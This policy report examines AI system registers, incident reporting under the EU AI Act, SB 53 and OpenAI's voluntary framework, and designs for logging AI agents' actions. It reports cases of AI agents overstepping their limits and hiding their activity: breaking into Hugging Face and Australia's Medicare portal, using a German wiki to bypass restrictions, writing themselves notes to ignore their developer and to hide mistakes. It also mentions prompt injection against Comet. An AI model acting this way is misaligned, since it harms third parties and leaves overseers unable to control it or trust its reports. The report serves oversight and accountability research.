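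Systems for critical infrastructure go on national registers instead. Systems for policing, migration and border control go into a section of the database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Even there, entries don't include a description of the system's data or logic, or a summary of how its use might affect fundamental rights. Any good reasons police may have to hide how a system works from the public don't explain why the summary is missing, since the public can't read this section.

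The European Commission's *Annex VIII* lists the fields in a public entry. The provider must give its contact details, the system's trade name and intended purpose, a short description of the system's data and logic, the countries where the system is available, and whether it is still on the market. The provider also uploads the instructions for use and its own declaration that the system complies with the law. A public authority that uses the system adds a summary of its assessment of the system's effects on fundamental rights.

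Outsiders could find the entries for systems that providers have exempted from the high-risk rules especially useful, because a wrong exemption lets a risky system escape most of the law. The Commission proposed abolishing these entries. Industry largely welcomed the idea, while civil society groups and some legislators warned of a loophole, according to *A view from Brussels*, a column from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The European Parliament and the member states' governments kept the duty to register these systems but reduced the information required, as *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains.

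Providers that exempt a system no longer have to summarise their reasons or list the countries where they sell it. They must still name the legal condition they rely on, for example that the system only does preparatory work for a human decision. Outsiders will be able to see that a company has exempted its product, but will have little information for judging whether the exemption is justified. National authorities can still ask for the full reasoning.

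### A duty to register, but nowhere to do it

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

The Omnibus postponed the rules that determine which AI systems are high-risk, but not Article 49, which requires companies to register those systems. The duty to register therefore began on 2 August 2026, more than a year before the definition of a high-risk system applies. *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* (Henning, 2026), a Euractiv article, reports that the Commission will not open the registration database until the second half of 2027. Until then, companies cannot register their systems and outsiders have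 no entries to examine.

Some systems may stay out of the database after it opens. High-risk systems already on the market before the postponed rules take effect will fall under the AI Act only if their design later changes significantly. A company that has sold one unit before then can keep selling the same model under this exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

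Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned in Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that the delay gives companies a reason to launch their riskiest products early. The wording of the exemption seems to cover registration too. If so, a hiring tool launched in November 2027 could be on sale for years without being registered. Frequent updates would make it harder to stay exempt, but the company would be the first to judge whether an update was significant.

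### What the British government publishes

The UK already has a working register. Public bodies describe their tools on a standard form, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, and the government publishes the records on its website. A record covers the tool's purpose, its owner, its part in decisions, its data and its risks.

The UK's algorithmic transparency scheme began in 2022, and in February 2024 the government announced that central departments would have to take part. The UK government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reported 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them from the previous 12 months, so the first two years or so, when the scheme was mostly voluntary, had produced only six. The OECD's *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* reported 125 records in April 2026, and Tesseract Academy's *The closest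 thing to a public register of government AI* has since reported 136, from 73 public bodies.

The standard applies to tools that significantly influence decisions or deal directly with the public, as the minister Ian Murray told Parliament in February 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026). The official guidance gives two examples: software that scores people to help decide whether they can receive benefits, and a chatbot on a local council's website. But the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* only encourages organisations outside central government to take part, so councils don't have to publish anything. A separate policy lets departments withhold sensitive information.

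The government promised that by the end of 2025 it would publish a record for every tool that departments had identified by March 2025 as falling under the standard. The OECD's article reports that the government kept this promise, which did not cover the public bodies attached to each department. Because the departments drew up the list themselves, outsiders cannot tell whether it is complete.

The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that in March 2026 the government assessed how well the records improve public understanding of algorithmic tools and trust in the government's use of them. An inaccurate record could still improve both, so the assessment doesn't show whether the records are correct.

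### Dutch and American audits

Official auditors in the Netherlands and the United States have checked their countries' registers. The Dutch government opened its Algorithm Register in December 2022 and left participation largely voluntary. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked central government organisations which AI systems they had. Seventy organisations reported 433 systems, some still experiments, and only 5% of these systems were in the register.

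US federal agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their uses of AI, with exemptions for defence and intelligence. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that 20 of the 23 agencies it examined had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses. Fifteen of the 20 inventories had missing or inaccurate data. By the end of 2024 agencies listed more than 1,700 uses, but the increase does not show how many uses they still left out.

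Both sets of auditors had the authority to question agencies directly, but a member of the public reading the Dutch register in 2024 could not have known that it contained one system in twenty.

### A register built by outsiders

Researchers can also compile a register without waiting for companies to file entries. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes 30 widely used AI agents, including ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code, chosen from 95 candidates. The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent using public documents and correspondence with the developers, but did not test the agents. A second researcher checked every entry, and the team archived the web pages it relied on.

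The team found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields, or 17%. The share was much higher for the eight safety fields recorded for each agent, at 135 of 240, or 56%. Developers had published no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and the team found no information on outside testing for 23. Only four agents had their own safety report, rather than one about the underlying model. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus each had information in only one.

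These figures measure what developers disclose, which may be less than what they do. The Index marks a field "none found" when the team found no public information, and "none" only when it confirmed that something does not exist. Official registers would benefit from the same distinction, because a reader can easily mistake an empty box for a negative answer. The team gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

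Comet is a web browser from the AI company Perplexity that can carry out tasks for its user. Its entry shows how much an auditor can learn from a register. The middle column of the table below summarises what Staufer and colleagues recorded about it.

| Subject | What the researchers found | What an auditor still could not tell |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Once it has a request, Comet works without asking for approval | How often it did something the user did not want |
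| Safety tests | No published tests of Comet by Perplexity or anyone else | Whether Perplexity ran tests and kept the results private |
| Security flaws | Outside researchers showed in 2025 that text on a web page could give Comet commands | How many users this affected, and whether the flaws remain |
| Identifying itself to websites | Perplexity publishes names by which websites can recognise some of its software, but Amazon threatened legal action over Comet not identifying itself | How much of Comet's activity websites can recognise |

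An auditor could use this entry to decide what to ask Perplexity. It also includes information Perplexity would have had little reason to include in its own entry, such as the security flaws and Amazon's complaint. But it gives no count of users or tasks, so nobody could use it to work out how often Comet causes harm.

The Index also leaves out specialised agents and those that companies use only internally, and it favours products from large developers. Its entries describe the agents as they were on 31 December 2025, and the products have had almost a year to change.

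### When the system changes and the entry doesn't

Official entries go out of date in the same way. An AI system can behave differently after its owner switches to another model, rewrites its standing instructions or connects it to a new tool, yet its name and purpose in the register may stay the same. Nine of the 30 agents in the Index let customers choose among models from different companies. HubSpot's agent builder selects the model automatically, while the business using it decides which tools the agent has and whether it needs approval to act. HubSpot's product description therefore covers many agents that behave differently.

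Suppose a city registers a tool that selects welfare claims for investigation. The tool flags a claimant in February, and the supplier installs a new model in March. The claimant complains in June, and an auditor tests the tool in July. The auditor would be testing a different model from the one that flagged the claimant, and a typical register entry would not show that the model had changed.

The EU will require providers to keep their entries up to date. This helps people who want to know about the current system, but an update can overwrite information an auditor needs about an earlier date. The table lists five fields that would let an auditor connect an entry to later evidence, along with the nearest equivalent to each in the EU's list.

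| Field | Why an auditor needs it | Nearest field in the EU database |
|---|---|---|
| Stable identifier | To match the entry to a complaint, court case or incident report | Trade name and any other "unambiguous reference" |
| Model version | To check that a test used the same model as the disputed decision | None |
| Date of each change | To work out what was running on a given day | None; only the current status |
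| Responsible organisation | To know who must answer questions | The provider, and the user if it is a public authority |
| Link to tests | To compare the owner's description with results | None required; some entries include a certificate from an outside body |

The UK government's *Algorithmic transparency records* gives each record a publication date and a version number, but the number refers to the reporting standard, not to the tool.

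Even with all five fields, an entry would still be the owner's account of its own system. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira et al., 2024) mentions that a system Rotterdam used to look for welfare fraud was biased against immigrants. Outsiders could have learned from an entry that the city had such a system, but they would have needed its data or the model itself to discover the bias. The paper points out that the AI Act, unlike the DSA, gives researchers and civil society no right to data. A researcher who finds a suspicious entry in the EU database will have no legal means under that Act to investigate it, and will have to persuade a regulator to do so.

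### Should small users have to register?

The Omnibus reduces some of the paperwork that small organisations reasonably worry about. For example, it lets all small and medium-sized providers set up a simplified quality management system, an option that the original law gave only to the very smallest. An entry in the database takes little work by comparison. For a system that its provider has exempted, the form now has seven items, three of which are names and contact details. The provider must write down its reasons for the exemption whether it registers or not. Abolishing these entries would have saved companies very little work and hidden the exemptions from the public.

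Keeping an entry accurate is more of a burden, particularly for an organisation that buys its AI from a supplier. A small council may not know when its supplier has changed the model behind a chatbot. It makes more sense for the supplier to record the model, its changes and its tests, and for the council to record only its own use. The EU database already works partly this way, since a public authority links to the provider's entry instead of describing the system again.

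Extending that arrangement to private companies would fill the largest gap in the EU's design. An employer that uses a high-risk hiring tool could register in minutes by giving its name, a contact and a link to the provider's entry. Some suppliers would object that rivals could use the register to identify their customers. That is a real drawback for them, but job applicants' interest in checking what an employer tells them seems more important. For low-risk tools, such as a shop's program for writing product descriptions, the public would gain too little to justify even a short form.

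A voluntary register would spare small organisations any obligation, but the British and Dutch figures suggest that most systems would go unregistered. The organisations that did volunteer would probably be those most comfortable with scrutiny, so the register would also make AI use look safer than it is.

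## What can incident reports show about deployed AI?

Unlike a register entry, which describes what an AI system is for, an incident report describes something that went wrong. Some incident records are compiled from news stories, some go confidentially to an authority, and some come from the companies themselves. The number of entries in each record depends both on how often AI systems fail and on which events people decide to include.

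### Databases built from the news

The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit called the Responsible AI Collaborative, accepts submissions from anyone. Its editors review them and group all the articles about one event into a single entry. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a monitor that uses software to find and classify news articles. The monitor distinguishes incidents, in which AI has caused harm, from hazards, in which AI could plausibly cause harm.

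A hazard entry can record a warning rather than an event. The OECD's *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025) covers OpenAI's warning about its own future models. The OECD labels it a hazard and explains that the articles describe a credible risk but no actual harm. This explanation gives readers a basis for disagreeing with the label. But anyone who only counted entries would count a company's warning alongside real failures.

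These databases also depend on what journalists and companies make public. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list compiled by a group that evaluates AI models, includes 24 incidents from public documents. Of these, 21 come from the system cards that Anthropic publishes with its models, and three from an OpenAI blog post. METR could list only incidents that a company had described in enough detail, so these counts don't show that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's.

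### What companies must tell the authorities

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Such incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Because the EU has postponed the rules on which systems are high-risk, this duty will probably have little effect before December 2027.

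Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have a separate duty to report incidents. The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines for reporting to the European Commission's AI Office. In California, a 2025 law, SB 53, requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

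OpenAI also has a voluntary scheme, which it announced in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. "Misalignment" here means a model pursuing aims or taking actions its developer did not intend. According to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, any employee can flag a suspected case, and OpenAI's safety and alignment teams review it.

| Record | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who sees it | What the public gets |
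|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Someone submits a report of harm or near-harm | None | Everyone | The entry and its sources |
| OECD monitor | Software finds news of an incident or hazard | None | Everyone | The entry, its sources and the reason for its label |
| AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of infrastructure | National authorities | No required publication |
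| EU code for general-purpose models | A serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | As above, but 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No required publication |
| California's SB 53 | Mainly deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm; also some deception of the developer by a model | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | The Office of Emergency Services | Anonymous yearly totals, from 2027 |
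| OpenAI's framework | OpenAI judges that a case of misalignment merits disclosure | 6 or 12 business days; longer for complex cases | Everyone, once OpenAI publishes | A report on each case |

The legal deadlines generally start when the company learns of an incident or of its model's part in it, so they do not limit how long an incident can go unnoticed. The reporting criteria also leave gaps. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. Nobody died or was injured, so SB 53 probably did not require a report. The EU code's category of cybersecurity breaches fits better, but the agent was internal and the website was outside the EU. If OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office, the public would not necessarily know.

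### OpenAI's published cases

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. According to OpenAI's account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

OpenAI was slower to disclose that its agents had been using a German wiki as a message board. It kept quiet for weeks, according to *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), and outsiders reported the case first. OpenAI then promised a disclosure framework, which it published on 16 September with six cases. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) points out that the framework is voluntary, so the company can still conceal other incidents.

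By 16 October, OpenAI's disclosure page had 19 cases, most dating from May or June (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). The four newest entries described events in June, three of which OpenAI did not learn about until August or September.

The 19 cases cover more than 19 events. One case covers 27 separate notes in which an unreleased model gave itself instructions, such as to ignore messages from its developer. Another covers notes about hiding mistakes, which OpenAI says happened "many" times. A third combines uploads to public websites in October 2025 and January 2026. A database that recorded each event separately would show a much larger number for the same behaviour. The date of the earliest case is also unclear, since Fried and Sabin put it in October and Forlini's later article puts it in January.

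OpenAI also knew of many more episodes than it had published. By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes. Many of those may prove harmless, but the public can read only the cases OpenAI chose to publish.

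The events in Australia revealed one omission. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that OpenAI judged an incident involving the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare to be below its threshold for disclosure because it "seemed consistent with public access". But according to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent had tried and failed to get non-public medical data from the institute. Safety investigators in other industries value such near misses because the next attempt may succeed.

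Most of the published cases come from training and testing OpenAI's agents rather than from customer use. These cases can show kinds of misbehaviour that might also occur in products, but not how often customers encounter them.

### The Medicare breach

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. After failing to get the institute's data, the agent turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records or personal information. The dates below come mainly from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government gave to parliament in November.

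| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has documented the breach internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security team sees the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The team confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
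| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the breach public | 96 |

In a public apology, summarised by Smalley and Greig, OpenAI said it had waited because it wanted to give the government a full account, but admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. It had sent its email to an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Delays within the government then meant that the Prime Minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email.

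A 15-day deadline starting on 12 August would have expired on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI sent its email but still 69 days after the breach. About two-thirds of the time between the breach and the email passed before the company documented what its agent had done, and no reporting deadline would have shortened that part. Closer monitoring might have shortened it, and OpenAI says its current systems would have detected the activity and alerted staff.

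### What outsiders could verify

Outsiders could check OpenAI's account most easily where someone else held evidence. Services Australia ran the breached portal, so it could confirm the vulnerability itself. The documents in parliament then let anyone compare what OpenAI and the government knew on each date. The public still cannot verify that the agent saw no patient records, and the government has not released the full report of its own review.

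The agents posted on the German wiki, which OpenAI did not control. Researchers also found visits from internet addresses associated with OpenAI, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. They therefore had evidence of what had happened and who was responsible. For the Hugging Face break-in, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the models' behaviour separately from OpenAI and published their own report.

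By contrast, only OpenAI is likely to have the full evidence for the 27 notes that its unreleased model wrote to itself. In another case, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. OpenAI did not name the website and did not immediately respond when Fortune asked. If OpenAI named it, outsiders could at least ask the website's owner to confirm the account. To find unreported incidents, they would need something closer to routine logs of what agents do.

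### What researchers learned from crash reports

Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies that make or operate self-driving cars or cars with advanced driver assistance to report crashes. A crash can be reportable if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so handing control back to the driver at the last moment does not exempt it. In June 2025, NHTSA extended the deadline for reporting serious crashes from one day to five. It publishes the individual reports, but companies can ask it to withhold some details as confidential business information. Tesla has used this option to withhold descriptions of how its crashes happened.

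These triggers are much more objective than OpenAI's, because a company can more easily dispute whether an agent's behaviour was misaligned than whether an airbag inflated.

NHTSA's first batch of data, in June 2022, listed 392 crashes of cars with driver assistance, including 273 Teslas and 90 Hondas. Tesla then had about 830,000 such cars on US roads and Honda about six million. Tesla therefore had 33 reported crashes per 100,000 cars, 22 times Honda's rate of 1.5.

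The comparison does not show that Tesla's system was 22 times as dangerous. Many Teslas send crash data to the company automatically, while other carmakers often learn of a crash only if a customer complains. Tesla drivers may also have used driver assistance for more of their journeys. Without data on the miles driven with each system on, researchers could not tell whether Tesla's system was more dangerous, more heavily used or better monitored.

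The study of Waymo's driverless taxis, which did have mileage data, found about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles (about 15 crashes over 7.14 million miles), less than half the rate for human drivers. Uneven reporting complicated this comparison too. About a third of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so the researchers had to raise the injury crash rate for human drivers.

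Companies can also file misleading reports. In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, which was visible on video, and the company later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. NHTSA could punish the omission because the law required a full report, but a company that leaves something out of a voluntary disclosure may not have broken any rule.

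### From incidents to rates

Suppose one company reports ten incidents in 1 million agent tasks, and another reports four in 100,000. The first has more incidents but a lower rate:

- 10 ÷ 1,000,000 = 1 incident per 100,000 tasks
- 4 ÷ 100,000 = 4 incidents per 100,000 tasks

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If the two companies had the same true rate, the second would have four or more of the 14 incidents only about 3% of the time. But differences in reporting could easily explain it. If the first company finds and reports only one incident in ten, it had 100 incidents, or 10 per 100,000 tasks. If the second reports everything, its true rate is 4 per 100,000, so it is safer than the first despite its higher reported rate.

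OpenAI has given some figures that could serve as denominators. AI News reports that OpenAI used an AI model to monitor tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents, and that each of the most common kinds of misbehaviour affected less than 1% of the traffic. For scale, 1% of 10 million runs is 100,000. The monitor found every incident that employees had reported and some they had not, so a record based only on employees' reports would have been incomplete.

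OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of "billions" of training and evaluation runs. The 19 published cases can't be used to calculate an incident rate, because OpenAI selected them and some cover many events. Dividing them by one billion runs would give about one in 53 million, but if 10,000 of the episodes under examination turned out to be genuine misbehaviour by OpenAI's agents, the rate would be one in 100,000, more than 500 times as high. To calculate a real rate, researchers would need to know how many runs OpenAI examined, how many incidents it confirmed, and how many its monitoring was likely to miss.

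### Should reports be confidential?

Confidential reporting can bring out incidents that people would otherwise hide. Since 1976, US pilots and other aviation workers have been able to report mistakes and near misses to a system run by NASA, which removes names before sharing the reports. The aviation regulator does not use the reports to punish people, except in cases such as crimes and accidents. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. Pilots who feared losing their licences would have much less reason to describe an error that nobody else had noticed.

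AI companies have similar reasons to stay silent. A published incident can lead to lawsuits, embarrass the company and give attackers ideas, and a company that looks hard for problems will have more to publish. METR's list includes two incidents that companies shared anonymously, which suggests that confidentiality can bring out some cases that would otherwise stay private. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine safety-critical industries, treats anonymity, enforcement and what happens after a report as separate choices. A government could therefore protect an employee who reports a near miss and still penalise a company that hides a break-in.

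The case for publication is strongest when an incident affects people outside the company. The owner of a breached website needs to know quickly to repair the site and check what the agent took. Researchers need individual reports to find patterns that a regulator has missed, and the public needs some way to judge whether the regulator acts on the reports it receives. If only a yearly total is published, as SB 53 requires, nobody outside the government can do much of this.

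Confidential incident reports can still be made public. NASA, for example, publishes aviation reports without names in a searchable database. Anonymity would be harder to preserve for AI because only a few companies make the leading models, so the details of an incident may identify the developer. Regulators could wait until the affected parties had fixed any security flaw, then publish the type of system, the harm, the dates and the amount of use examined. They would have less reason to withhold the developer's name if the incident had harmed someone other than the developer.

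Australia seems to be moving towards compulsory reporting. The government has accepted a recommendation to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). It also plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies for not "rapidly" notifying it of cybersecurity incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Another recommendation is to consider making it a crime for a company not to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm. That could encourage better safeguards, but also make companies reluctant to document incidents that prosecutors might use against them. Counting prompt reporting in a company's favour would reduce that risk.

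## What would a record of AI agents' actions contain?

Agents act on systems that belong to other people, so several parties usually hold different parts of the evidence. When an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal, the agency that ran the portal could confirm the vulnerability, but only OpenAI knew what it had asked the agent to do.

### Who sees each step

An agent's work has roughly five steps. The table shows these steps for a hypothetical agent that buys a printer. The deployer is the company that runs the agent and offers it to users. It may be a different company from the developer, which built the underlying model. For example, Microsoft puts OpenAI's models into its own products.

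| Step | Example | Who can normally see it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Buy me a printer for no more than €200" | User and deployer |
| Plan | Compare three shops and order from the cheapest | Deployer, if the model's reasoning is readable |
| Tool call | The agent sends an order to a shop's checkout | Deployer and shop |
| Effect | The shop charges the user's card and sends the printer | Shop, bank and user |
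| Correction | The user cancels and gets a refund | Shop, bank and user |

The developer sees none of these steps unless it also deploys the agent or the deployer shares its data. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) explains that a deployer can see all of an agent's inputs and outputs, though it may choose not to keep them. A tool provider sees only what concerns its own service. So the shop does not know about the €200 limit, and the deployer may never hear about the refund. An auditor would need records from both to check whether the agent had followed its instructions.

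Mistakes are harder to trace when agents deal with other agents. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a user who asks for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket. Any of the three agents could have made the mistake, and the user cannot tell which company to ask for a refund.

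### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

Chan and colleagues' 2024 paper examines three ways to make agents' actions visible: identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs.

An agent identifier is a label that lets other parties recognize that they are dealing with an agent, and possibly which one. It could be a line in the header of a web request or a watermark on an image. Designers have to decide which actions carry the label, who can read it and how specific it is. It can range from showing only that some agent is involved to identifying one "instance", the copy of an agent that works for a particular user with its own tools, memory and permissions. Two instances of the same product can behave very differently, so an investigator needs to know which one acted.

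An identifier could also link to an "agent card". This would list test results and past incidents for the underlying system, the instance's goal, tools and permissions, and the people and companies responsible for it. Unlike a register entry, which describes a product, the card would cover the particular instance that acted. Someone would have to check the card, though. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) notes that the company TRUSTe often certified websites' privacy policies without checking them. One researcher found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than those without.

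Online services already issue access tokens, which are digital passes for software, but *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) points out that these usually identify only a user or a device and do not work across services. If one agent defrauded five shops, the shops could not tell from the tokens that they had dealt with the same agent. Tokens also do not link an agent to any sub-agents it creates to do part of a task.

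The 2025 paper suggests linking agents to a legally responsible person or company, as number plates link cars to drivers. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and release it only when someone has a good reason to ask, as internet providers do when they identify customers in criminal investigations.

In real-time monitoring, software checks an agent's actions as they happen and can block or pause them. It works best for clear rules, such as a spending limit, but can also detect patterns across many agents, such as prices that rise together. It does not require anyone to store the agent's activity, which protects privacy but leaves investigators no record to examine if the monitor misses something.

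An activity log can be a brief summary or include every input, tool call and change to the agent's memory. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that agents have an advantage over human workers because developers can design them to record their own activity automatically. Some logs would have to outlast the agent, because a problem such as bias in a hiring agent may become clear only after it has made many decisions.

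### Linking the records

More recent proposals try to connect the records that different parties hold. In Kühlewind and Birkholz's design, the user's software records the instruction and any approvals, the agent records its actions and any work it delegates, and the shop records what it received and did. A service independent of all three collects the records, which carry the same trace number so that an auditor can put them in order.

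The shop's record matters because, as *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) points out, an agent's actions may otherwise leave no trace outside its own log, and agents often record their own approvals. The paper also distinguishes a logged confirmation from permission tied to the details of the action. An auditor can't tell from "user confirmed" what the user agreed to, but can check "user allowed one printer for up to €200" against the bill.

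Kühlewind and Birkholz admit that their design fails if a service refuses to record what happened or if all the operators collude. It could also require a lot of resources. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), the links that show how one event led to another take more resources to record and search than any other part of a log.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes that developers build the logging system and that deployers adjust it to the agent's job and protect the logs. When several agents work together, whoever runs the system that coordinates them would keep the audit trail coherent. This seems sensible for agents inside one company, but nobody coordinates the three agents in the flight example.

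### What companies use now

Companies already log and monitor their agents, and some common tools for building agents can record actions or ask a user for approval. Most other measures are still only proposals.

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, but the main rules for those systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that the Act does not specify what the log of an agent's session should contain. A security standard from OWASP, a non-profit, is more precise. For security-critical actions that an AI system initiates, it calls for a record of the approver's identity, the time, the details of the action and the outcome of the decision.

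Two broader logging standards were unfinished when *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reviewed them in June 2026. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft. It describes common requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. The European one, prEN 18229-1, was at an earlier stage. According to VDE, a German engineering association, it covers how to choose which events to log based on risk, and what to log for monitoring after a system goes on sale.

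The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, is discussing agents but has not agreed on a format for auditing them. Kühlewind's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026) requested a session on the subject, but the IETF declined the request in July 2026. The session took place at a later meeting in San Francisco, which Flanagan (2026) describes in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*. Kühlewind and Birkholz's design is an individual draft that the IETF has not endorsed. Sato's *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), which proposes a standard package of evidence for regulators to inspect, has the same status. At a separate July session, participants supported a working group on how agents communicate but did not support its proposed scope (IETF, *Minutes — Agent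 Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF*).

Identifiers are no further along. The US standards agency, NIST, published Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) in a blog series in October. In August, Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said the government had no unified system across its agencies for identifying agents, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

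Fuller records are possible. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) reports that rules for vehicle software already require end-to-end traceability. Agents in power grids, robotics and communication networks face no equivalent requirement, and the paper predicts that one will come only after a serious incident.

### A sample entry

The entry below draws on Kühlewind and Birkholz's sample records and OWASP's list. It adds the model version and any reversal, which those sample records lack. The companies and figures are invented.

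| Field | Sample entry | Best source |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Task 88213, action 17, agent instance 5521 | Deployer |
| Time | 12 March 2027, 14:03 | Shop |
| Model version | Example Model 4.1, running in agent software 3.2 | Deployer |
| Deployer | Example Assistants Ltd | Deployer |
| Tool | Checkout of Example Electronics | Shop |
| Type of action | Purchase of goods | Shop |
| Authority given | One printer, at most €200 in total, until midnight | User |
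| Human approval | User approved "printer, €189" at 14:02 | User |
| Outcome | Order accepted; €213.90 charged, including €24.90 for delivery | Shop |
| Reversal | User cancelled on 13 March; shop refunded €213.90 on 16 March | Shop |

The agent spent €13.90 more than the user had allowed. This might look like an approved purchase in the deployer's log and an ordinary order in the shop's log. An auditor can find the mistake only by comparing the user's limit, the approval and the bill.

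The entry lists the model and the agent software separately because a change to either could have caused the mistake. *Agentic process evidence* proposes a similar separation for code that AI systems write.

The reversal field shows whether the harm lasted. Banks can already void fraudulent payments, and Chan and colleagues' 2025 paper proposes similar "rollbacks" for other agent actions. Some harms, such as an injury caused by a robot, cannot be undone. Reversals are an imperfect sign of failure, since people return purchases for many reasons. But a sudden rise in reversals after a model update would be worth investigating.

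The entry leaves out the agent's plan. The Singapore Consensus recommends that developers also log an agent's reasoning, including the plans it rejected. These logs could explain why the agent ignored the delivery charge, but they can be very long and may repeat private details from the conversation. The deployer could store them separately and produce them if someone investigates the purchase.

### Who should see which fields

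Chan and colleagues' 2024 paper suggests that each party should get the least access that its purpose requires. Access can vary in detail, from totals to records without names to records that identify people, and in quantity, from the whole archive to a few records requested with a justification. The table applies this principle to the sample entry.

| Field | Access | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer, model version, type of action | Public, as monthly totals | Anyone could see how much each product does, and large totals do not identify users |
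| Outcome and reversal | Public as totals; vetted researchers entry by entry | Totals can reveal a rise in failures, but researchers need the entries to explain it |
| Tool | Public by category; vetted researchers by name | A fault may affect one shop, but publishing every shop's name would reveal its sales |
| Authority given and human approval | Vetted researchers, without names or the user's own words | Researchers can check whether agents exceed their limits, but a user's wording may reveal an illness or a debt |
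| Identifier and exact time | Vetted researchers get the date and codes that change with each study; regulators get the originals | Researchers can connect the steps of one task but cannot follow a person between studies |
| User's name and full instruction | Regulators, for a specific case | A regulator may need them to establish responsibility or arrange compensation |

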